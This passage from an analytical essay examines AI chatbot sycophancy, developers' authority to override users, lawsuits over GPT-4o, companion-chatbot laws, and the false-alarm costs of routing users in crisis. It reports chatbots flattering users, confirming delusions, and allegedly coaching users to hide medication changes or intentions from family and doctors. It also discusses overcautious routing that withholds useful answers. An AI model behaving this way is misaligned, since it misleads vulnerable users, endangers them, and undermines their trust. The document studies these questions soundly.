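| Cheng and colleagues: endorsement in a quarrel, one conversation | Yes, over disapproval | Inferred from weaker intentions to apologise | More willingness to apologise; later outcome unknown |
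| Ibrahim and colleagues: agreeable advice, three weeks | Yes, in a separate experiment | Slightly, in satisfaction with social life | Slightly, on that measure |
| Sharma and colleagues: conversations that risk distorting beliefs, values or actions | Yes, judging by thumbs-up | Yes for those who voiced regret; unknown for the rest | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: extra sycophancy in economic decisions | No | It removes most of the benefit of advice | Yes, but nothing franker than the default |
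| Naveed and Fain: default sycophancy in policy talk and emails | Yes, over an accuracy-first model | No harm found | No better emails |
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking, four weeks | Yes, but less each week | More attachment, no change in health | No difference in health |

The gap between user satisfaction and user interest is best established for advice about personal relationships. Users like agreement on this subject, and Claude agrees with them more than it does on most others. In the experiments, this agreement affected how people treat others and how satisfied they are with them, but the effects over several weeks were small. This evidence could justify a franker default for relationship advice, but hardly taking a model away from people who want it.

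For practical decisions, the gap between satisfaction and interest is mostly inferred. The café owner would plausibly lose money by acting on praise, and considerable evidence shows that models give way on facts when users press them. But no experiment here followed anyone through a decision that large, and an ordinary chatbot helped with smaller ones. For companionship, the trials support the prediction that people will enjoy a very warm chatbot less over time, but not the claim that it makes the average user unwell.

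Most participants were American or British adults who volunteered for online studies, and the longest trial lasted four weeks. Many of the people who protested at the loss of GPT-4o had used it for months with its memory of earlier conversations turned on, a feature that Ibrahim and colleagues switched off. Over months, the effects might grow, or people might adjust, as they did to the colder chatbots. All of these studies appeared after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, so it could not have learned from them which would happen.

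Trials are least informative about people who are losing touch with reality, who also face the gravest harm, because no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. A developer has to rely on case records and the likely mechanism of harm. It can defend doing so because the possible harm is severe and these users' high ratings are poor evidence that the chatbot is helping them. This defence applies to conversations with signs of delusion, but not to every user who likes compliments.

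## Who is entitled to decide

Even if a developer has good evidence that a franker default would help most people who ask its chatbot about a quarrel, it still has to show that it is entitled to make that decision. Similarly, a neighbour may be right that you drink too much without being entitled to pour away your wine.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a similar distinction for governments in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A decision has output legitimacy if it works well for the people it affects, and input legitimacy if those people had a proper say in it. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 had some of both, because the model was praising bad ideas and users were demanding a change. Its routing of emotional conversations that September may have had good results, but affected users had no say, and many who noticed objected.

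Customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country, so a developer needs less input legitimacy than a parliament does. It also matters whose input the developer gets. If most of ChatGPT's users voted to make the retired bus driver's chatbot blunter, he would still have almost no say in how he spends his evenings.

### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that takes account of both results and the right to decide. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another when two conditions hold:

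1. The second person would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the first person's directions than by weighing those reasons herself.
2. On this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Authority in this sense varies with the person and the subject. In one of Raz's examples, a government may have authority on drug safety over most people but not over an expert pharmacologist. He later added that people must be able to find out that somebody has authority over them, which counts against any override that users can't detect.

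Raz's test applies to directives, which a developer does not give its users. The café owner is free to ignore what her chatbot writes. But the developer decides how the chatbot answers her, so we can still ask whether she would follow her own reasons better by leaving that decision to the developer than by making it herself. Raz includes reasons she has failed to notice, but a developer should count only aims she would recognise as hers. Otherwise it could pass the test merely by being confident in its own values.

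Factual correction easily passes the test. The café owner wants to keep her savings, and she is more likely to if the chatbot mentions the missing wages. People lose nothing important by getting help with a payroll, and she still decides whether to sign the lease. But the developer has authority only where its model is accurate. If she has sold pastries on that street for ten years, she may know more about its customers than the model does, which would put her in the same position as the pharmacologist.

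A developer can claim some authority over how its model gives life advice, but hardly any over what the user should do. Someone who asks whether to leave her partner may decide better if the chatbot points out that it has heard only one side. But because it has heard only one side, its opinion on whether she should leave deserves little deference. People also have reason to decide for themselves whom to live with, even if they decide badly.

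The choice of a companion mostly fails the second condition. We would think it strange to let a company pick the bus driver's friends, even if it picked better ones. One might object that a chatbot is a commercial product, not a friend. Raz's view gives this objection some support, because he thought autonomy valuable only when people use it for worthwhile pursuits. But he also opposed coercing or manipulating people out of harmless pursuits, however worthless, because this damages their autonomy more generally.

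The result changes if the bus driver wishes he could stop, because a limit he has asked for helps him carry out his own decision. It also changes for someone who is losing touch with reality. That person would act much better with outside help, and the value of deciding for oneself depends on an ability that the illness has impaired.

### What a developer knows and what it owes

Developers can see patterns that no single user can. In autumn 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, which would be 560,000 people,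 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% might be unusually attached to the chatbot.

The bus driver could not have learned any of this just by thinking about it. But the link between heavy use and poor outcomes doesn't show which caused the other, and a company's data help users only if the company studies the data for that purpose. OpenAI's investigations team had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Journalists at the New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

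A developer also can't infer much about any one user from what it knows about users in general. OpenAI acknowledges that its models rarely have full information about a user's situation. Suppose it built a detector that caught 90% of the people with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 1% of everybody else. Among 800 million users, the detector would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only 6% of those it flagged would have the signs. A developer that overrode everyone it flagged would be responding to a real problem, but most of the people it overrode would not have that problem.

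A developer can also claim a right to act because it helped create the attachment. OpenAI had early warning of the risk. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, OpenAI staff debated Replika, an app that used its technology and whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Some employees thought the arrangement too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually parted ways.

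A company with this history can't disclaim responsibility for its users' habits, but that responsibility doesn't make it the best judge of the remedy. A doctor who has made a patient dependent on sleeping pills must do something about it, but the patient would still be wise to get a second opinion. The doctor's responsibility also limits what the doctor may do, since stopping the pills overnight could be worse than continuing them.

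### Usage targets inside OpenAI

The patient would want that second opinion even more if the doctor earned money from every pill. OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used their inventions. By April 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, such figures outweighed the tone team's doubts about the flattering GPT-4o.

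Six months later, in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people who could see it. He wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which it had forbidden outside developers to offer since 2021.

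This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI decided wrongly each time. Users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, and the company had updated the model that October to recognise distress better. Return visits can be a sign that ChatGPT is useful, as OpenAI maintains, but staff who have to raise daily use by 5% could also do it by making the model flatter users.

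The conflict also makes a developer's reasons for some overrides more believable than its reasons for others. OpenAI knew that making GPT-5 less validating might displease users, so its stated concern for them deserves more trust than if the change had been certain to increase use. Its reasons for loosening a safeguard just after issuing a growth target deserve less trust.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

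OpenAI also has an interest in avoiding liability, which usually favours caution. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a November 2025 motion to coordinate eight suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases early in 2026. By June the proceeding included at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

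Plaintiffs blame what they call GPT-4o's "sycophantic design". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains their argument that a system built to please people will confirm the beliefs that endanger the most vulnerable. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", which could defeat the claim because product liability law traditionally covers products, not services. A court in a similar case against Character.AI treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features.

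Some complaints also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google presented its Gemini model. If true, this is a clearer case of competition overriding safety than anything in the usage memo, but the courts have so far decided little about the facts. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit proceed over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge decided only that the suit could run alongside a separate one over the mother's death.

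Flattery is more central to some of these cases than to others. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, say ChatGPT refused to advise him on drugs until GPT-4o arrived and began to discuss doses as confidently as a doctor. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, say GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. A model could give either kind of advice without flattering the user. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that Wan died the day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a retirement it had announced two weeks earlier. In both cases OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

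States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company misled people about how safe its products were, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026), so judges may end up deciding some of what developers now decide. OpenAI has answered that no system is perfect and that it will keep improving its protections.

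All of these suits accuse OpenAI of protecting people too little. The bus driver would struggle to sue over a chatbot that had become too guarded, because a court would probably not recognise any injury to him. A developer that fears lawsuits and wants to grow therefore has reason to be overcautious about rare disasters and to please everyone else. Neither motive gives it much reason to worry about the café owner's savings or the man who should have apologised to his sister, although researchers' best evidence that flattery does harm concerns quarrels.

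### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors also know more than the people who pay them. We trust their judgment partly because the law makes them fiduciaries, people who must put a client's interest before their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that gather people's data and invite their trust should owe them similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. For example, he and Jonathan Zittrain argued that a map service should not recommend a route past a pancake restaurant just because the restaurant paid it $20.

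The argument applies well to chatbots, since people tell them about their marriages and illnesses and then act on the replies. A developer with a duty of loyalty could not flatter the café owner to keep her subscribing, and would probably have to warn her about the wages.

But fiduciaries usually advise rather than overrule. A lawyer may urge a client to accept a settlement but must follow her decision to refuse it, and a doctor needs a patient's consent. Trustees can sometimes withhold money from the person they serve, but only because someone with the right to grant that power gave it to them. No one has appointed OpenAI as the bus driver's trustee. Balkin's model would therefore forbid much flattery that serves the company, but it would not entitle the company to refuse praise that a user has knowingly requested.

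Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, doubted that the model could work. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they pointed out that most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders. A further duty to users would divide that loyalty. They thought the comparison with doctors was misleading, because a doctor may face an occasional conflict of interest, while a company that makes its money by holding people's attention has one built into its business. They also worried that the fiduciary label would make such companies look trustworthy and draw effort away from stronger measures, such as limits on their size or business models.

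In reply to the first objection, Balkin argued that companies must obey the law even when it costs their stockholders money, so a legislature could require them to put users first. The conflict is also milder for OpenAI and Anthropic than for the social networks that Khan and Pozen had in mind. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. However, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance. Many of the two companies' customers pay by subscription, so the companies depend less on attention, but the Code Orange memo suggests that attention still matters a great deal. Khan and Pozen's objection therefore still holds against a developer that merely declares itself loyal, but it is much weaker against a duty that users could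 enforce in court.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object on similar grounds to Anthropic's comparison of Claude with an experienced senior professional. They argue that society gives professionals discretion because clients can sue them and regulators can take away their licences, and neither can happen to Claude. This is true of Claude but less true of Anthropic, which a court could hold liable for what Claude does. They also counted 17 outside commenters who had been able to challenge the constitution before Anthropic published it. All were apparently based in the United States or Europe, and Wimmer and colleagues could not identify a human rights expert among them.

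### Users through choice and exit

If a developer lacks the standing to decide for the bus driver, the obvious alternative is to let him decide. He has the best claim to choose his own companion, and he knows things about his evenings that a company doesn't. Choice works less well for the café owner, because she can't choose sensibly between two models if she mistakes one's flattery for an honest assessment.

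Users can also leave, which in most markets disciplines a company that treats them badly. This works only if they have an alternative. Fortune estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced its retirement (the 800,000 mentioned earlier is based on weekly users). That would be plenty of customers for a small company, but only OpenAI could sell them GPT-4o. Those who moved to a rival had to rebuild a relationship, so the most attached users would lose the most by leaving, even though they had the most reason to leave in protest.

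Developers can learn more from complaints than from cancelled subscriptions, which don't show what was wrong. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users complained about its removal. But the people who complain may have little in common with the people a decision affects. Users who believed GPT-4o's praise were unlikely to campaign for a franker model, and those it had drawn into delusions were among the least able to see the need for one.

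### Public consultation

A developer can get a broader view by asking a sample of people who haven't volunteered an opinion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for the Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where values differ, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and scored possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (something the model should avoid) to 10 (something it should do) (Hitzig et al.).

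OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the standards of the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposed changes to the Spec's wording. Separately, a model looked for patterns and tested which wording would raise agreement. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical.

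The 80% agreement rate is encouraging but hard to interpret. It probably counts pairs of answers, in which case random guesses would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, so it may have matched the participants because of that training and not because the Spec reflected their views.

The design has a weakness for judging overrides because participants ranked answers by preference, and developers use much the same method to collect the ratings that teach models to flatter. These participants were at least not rating praise of themselves, and they gave reasons. But they judged each answer in isolation. OpenAI mentions, for example, that participants considered erotica without weighing emotional reliance. A participant may like a warm reply to one invented message without believing that a lonely man should get such replies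 every evening for a year.

Participants also had little power. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the proposals and made the decisions, and it did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It was also less willing to change higher-ranking rules in the Spec, where public consent matters most because users can't switch those rules off. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated parts.

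The process is more open inside the company. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. In 2025 OpenAI also formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. Both arrangements should improve OpenAI's decisions, and therefore their output legitimacy, but neither gives users a say. To give them one, a developer would have to ask a random sample of the people an override affects whether to adopt it, show them the evidence on both sides, and agree beforehand to publish its reasons if it rejected their advice.

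### Legislators

Elected legislators can claim to decide for the public in a way that OpenAI can't, and they don't gain when people spend longer talking to ChatGPT. Several governments now regulate companion chatbots, roughly those that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations.

| | In force | Flattery | Time and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | No specific rule | Reminder at least every three hours that the companion is an AI |
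| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | No rule | Break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | No "excessively catering to users", adults included | Reminder every two hours for users who show signs of dependence |
| California's SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | No disproportionate praise or flattery of under-18s | One hour per session and two hours a day for under-18s, unless a parent changes it |

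When California was considering SB 243, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called sycophancy the chief concern about companion chatbots. The version of the bill it analysed would have required companies to take reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximising engagement. The final law (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) omits this requirement. It requires companies to tell users who might think otherwise that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a broadly similar law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*.

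California went much further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also bars a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or from discouraging breaks. OpenAI supported the law and, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, already puts users it believes to be under 18 into a version of ChatGPT whose protections they can't turn off.

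Raz's second condition explains why most people accept this for a child of twelve but would resent it for themselves. We think it matters less that children decide for themselves, and we already let parents and schools decide much for them. But the law may also affect adults, because a company must either establish its users' ages or give everybody most of the protections meant for children. A developer that would rather not check ages could end up limiting flattery for the bus driver.

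Only China's rules restrict flattery of adults directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists "excessively catering to users" among the prohibited activities, along with inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships. It is unclear from the English summary whether catering is prohibited in itself or only when it has those effects. The rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so they would cover the bus driver's companion but probably not the café owner's business adviser, even though the café owner has the stronger case for protection by Raz's test.

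China's example also shows why a government's decision isn't automatically more legitimate than a company's. Five government agencies, not an elected legislature, issued the rules. The article that bans excessive catering to users also bans content that violates "socialist core values", so the officials who judge whether a chatbot is too agreeable also judge whether its content is politically acceptable. Even an elected legislature has to write one rule for millions of people it knows less about than OpenAI does, and users can't escape a bad law by switching chatbots.

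American legislators have mostly left adults to settle the matter with the companies, but state attorneys general have intervened. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 of them sent the main developers a letter complaining of "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The letter is not law, so for now an American developer that makes its chatbot franker with adults is acting on its own authority. That authority is enough to justify pointing out the missing wages. To change the bus driver's companion for his own good, the developer needs his agreement, or signs that he is no longer able to give it.

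## Choosing the means and checking the result

A developer can be right that its users would benefit from a franker chatbot, and have the authority to give them one, but still choose a bad way to do it. It could teach the café owner to recognise flattery and let her decide what to do about it, or it could replace her model without telling her. The table ranks eight means by how much choice they leave the user, from most to least.

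| Means | Product example | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Anthropic's video on spotting sycophancy | Takes nothing away | Misses people who don't suspect anything |
| Tone settings | ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm | Users decide for themselves | Extra warmth may bring extra agreement |
| Break reminders | ChatGPT's prompts during long sessions | Cheap and easy to dismiss | People dismiss them |
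| Changed default with a switch | GPT-5's less agreeable default, with optional personalities | Helps people who never touch settings | The switch may not restore what they had |
| Routing with notice | Anthropic's crisis banner comes closest, though the model stays the same | Reaches people when they need it | Flags many people who are fine |
| Limits by age | ChatGPT for Teens | Leaves most adults alone | Misjudges some people's age |
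| Silent routing | ChatGPT's diversion of emotional conversations in 2025 | Doesn't interrupt someone in distress | Users can't contest what they can't see |
| Retirement | GPT-4o in February 2026 | Ends the harm if the model itself is dangerous | Takes the model from people it helped |

A developer should start near the top and move down only when a milder means has failed or clearly can't reach the people at risk. A video about flattery won't help someone who believes a chatbot has chosen him as a prophet. Whether users know about a change also matters, as well as how much choice it leaves them. Silent routing ranks above retirement because users keep their model for most conversations, but it is usually worse, because people who know a model has gone can at least object and look for another.

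Some means may be too mild to work. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* proposes a dashboard that would show people how long they spend with a chatbot and on what, but notes that research on such tools has found mixed results. A break reminder may also achieve nothing, because the bus driver can dismiss it with a tap. That is not a failure if he is content with his evenings, but if he wishes he could stop and still dismisses the reminder, he needs a limit that he sets in advance.

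### How users deal with flattery themselves

Explaining flattery to people is enough if those who understand it can handle it on their own. The same study gives some idea of how they try. The researchers searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 users in the second half of 2025. They read a selection closely to find themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

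Users often detected flattery by testing the chatbot. One person with a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked it twice in different words. One user noticed that mentioning feeling unwell and then asking whether bananas cause allergies drew an alarming answer, while a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas drew a balanced one. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts meant to reduce flattery, while some people just trained themselves to skip the compliments.

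These methods work for people who already suspect a problem. The café owner could test her chatbot with a plan she knows is bad, but she would have to doubt its praise first. An explanation can also come too late. One user felt sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it. After coming to see the flattery as a deliberate design choice, the user lost all motivation and gave up. The researchers suggest asking users during their first weeks how they want the chatbot to respond, once they have some experience of it but before they depend on its praise.

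Almost 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or something close to it, slightly more than the 9.5% that expressed serious concern. Users who liked it were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some wrote that validation had helped them recognise abuse or manage autistic meltdowns, and a few credited it with saving their lives. The researchers conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy altogether may be a mistake.

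The two percentages don't show that users are evenly divided. The search terms included "empathy", "friendliness" and "conversation", so the collection contains a lot besides flattery, and word lists are a crude way to judge sentiment. The comments also come from one forum in the months after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. The comments themselves are more useful than the percentages. One person who works in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it had taken immense courage to seek support. If that was true, as it may well have been, the reply was kind without being sycophantic. A developer that can separate warmth from undue agreement could keep such replies and still stop its model from praising bad budgets.

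### Whether a warm model has to agree

The best-known evidence that the two go together is an experiment that first appeared in 2025. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then gave the original and warm versions questions with known answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

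On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Most of the models did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

Training can damage a model regardless of the text's style, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

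Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models separately on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. The original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. On the test of common misconceptions, training on the originals lowered the three models' scores by 9, 9 and 3 points, while the warm rewrites lowered them by 9, 6 and 2. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short factual questions.

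Both findings could be right, because the two teams used different controls and different sizes of model. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm replies with cold ones, and the cold rewrites may have taught a concise style that suits factual questions. Shi and colleagues compared warm replies with untouched ones. They used models of about 8 billion parameters, which may lose old skills more easily than the much larger models that made up most of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment shows what happens in a frontier model whose developer trains for warmth and accuracy together.

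Shi and colleagues also found that a more selective instruction could avoid much of the loss. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its highest trivia score. But none of their eight prompts reduced sycophancy much. On a test of whether the model agrees with the user's stated view, GPT-4o-mini still agreed 89% of the time under the best prompt.

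Training on a mix of tones, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones to people in distress, helped a little, raising the Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%. Training the same model on warm chats had left that share almost unchanged, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

The effect of an agreeable manner also varies by model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small open models agreeable and disagreeable personas. The agreeable personas made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B considerably more sycophantic but had much less effect on GPT-OSS 20B. For some models, an explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. The paper recommends pairing a supportive persona with an explicit instruction to put accuracy first.

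A developer therefore can't assume that making its model colder will make it more honest. The model might lose the warmth that users like and keep most of the agreement that harms them. This fits an earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that a chatbot's endorsement, not its friendly tone, changed how people saw their quarrels. The better approach is to train against undue agreement directly, then check whether the model has become unpleasant.

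### Anthropic's trade-off

Anthropic did roughly this in tests it describes in a post about its users' wellbeing. One Claude model played a user over dozens of messages, and another graded the replies. Anthropic's late-2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

The new models did less well on a harder test, in which Anthropic had them continue real conversations that users had shared with older Claude models from the middle, to see whether they would change course. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. These figures look worse than they are, because Anthropic had not selected conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so many may have needed no correction. The differences between the models are more informative. Anthropic had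 trained Haiku to push back, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. It attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

Anthropic therefore made its larger model a little less frank, partly because frankness could annoy users. That may have been sensible, since people who find a model tiresome stop listening to it. But the decision favoured user satisfaction, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the apparent drawback. In similar tests with conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, so its gentler manner didn't stop it from changing course in the highest-stakes conversations.

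### Letting users set the tone

OpenAI has left much of the decision about ChatGPT's warmth to users. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1 and described the Instant version as "warmer by default". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that the update added styles called Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that in December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and formatting, which users can each set to more, less or default.

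When GPT-5.1 came out, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default could not suit more than 800 million people, some of whom want empathy while others want neutral answers. But she also saw a danger in giving people everything they ask for. If she could edit her husband's traits, she wrote, she might make him always agree with her, and it is "pretty clear why that wouldn't be a good idea". She said that where to draw the line is one of the central questions OpenAI debates.

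Tone settings suit the bus driver because he knows what kind of company he likes. They also let people adjust separately the qualities that a single default bundles together. The café owner could choose the Candid style and turn up the warmth, which may be close to what she needs. But most people never change a default, and she has no reason to look for a Candid setting while she thinks her chatbot is already candid.

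Simo told users that the presets change the style of ChatGPT's answers but not its capabilities. The warmth experiments give some reason to check this. If a model contradicts people less often at the warmest setting, a user who asked for a friendlier voice also gets worse advice without choosing it. A developer can test for this by giving the model the same flawed business plans at every setting and counting how often it mentions the flaw. If the rates differ, the developer should fix the difference or warn the user beside the control.

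### What routing costs when the detector is wrong

Routing is meant for people whom settings and explanations won't help. But most of the people a crisis detector flags will be fine, as with the detector for psychosis and mania in the earlier example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer screens 10 million chats, of which 0.15%, or 15,000, involve someone in crisis. The detector catches 90% of the crisis chats (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 98% of the others (its specificity). It would then reroute 13,500 chats correctly and 199,700 wrongly, and miss 1,500 crisis chats.

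The detector raises about 15 false alarms for every chat it flags correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged chat. Rerouting flagged chats does more good than harm overall if a correct reroute helps more than 15 times as much as a wrong one hurts.

A helpline banner passes this test easily. Anthropic's classifier scans for signs of suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide, and when it finds either, a banner on Claude.ai offers ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. A novelist who sees the banner loses a second or two and carries on with the same model. But locking people's accounts or contacting their families would be indefensible with 15 false alarms for each real crisis, unless a person reviewed every case first.

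Switching the model falls between these. A false alarm can spoil a conversation that mattered to somebody, and sometimes deprives them of a useful answer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes responded with crisis resources instead of answering. A commenter on Simo's post described ChatGPT as a friend who had helped during recovery from psychological abuse, and complained that the safety routing interfered too often.

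The benefit also depends on how much better the replacement is. If it prevents serious harm in one of every 100 crisis chats it receives, the 13,500 correct reroutes prevent 135 such harms, with almost 1,500 false alarms for each harm prevented. Many people would accept 1,500 awkward conversations to prevent one suicide attempt. But a developer would first have to show that the replacement prevents any attempts, and that a banner wouldn't prevent as many.

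Any developer that uses a detector accepts some limit on how many false alarms are worth one more correct alarm, so it should choose that limit deliberately. A developer that believed no number of irritated users can outweigh a life would have to reroute all 10 million chats, because the detector still misses 1,500 people. The next table compares the original design with two alternatives.

| Design | Crisis chats rerouted | Crisis chats not rerouted | Other chats rerouted | False alarms per correct reroute |
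|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 13,500 | 1,500 | 199,700 | 14.8 |
| Stricter detector (60% sensitivity, 99.8% specificity) | 9,000 | 6,000 | 19,970 | 2.2 |
| Original detector with a button to switch back | 10,800 | 4,200 | 39,940 | 3.7 |

The original detector catches 4,500 more crisis chats than the stricter one, but it also wrongly reroutes about 180,000 more non-crisis chats, or about 40 false alarms for each additional crisis chat it catches. A developer that would accept 15 false alarms per additional crisis chat, but not 40, should use the stricter detector.

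The last row assumes that 80% of the people whom the detector flags by mistake press the button to switch back, and so do 20% of the people in crisis. The button removes most of the false alarms, but 2,700 people who needed help also switch back. The developer can reduce the harm to them by leaving a helpline banner on the screen after they switch. The button also lets the developer learn how often users think they were flagged by mistake, which it could not learn by routing them silently.

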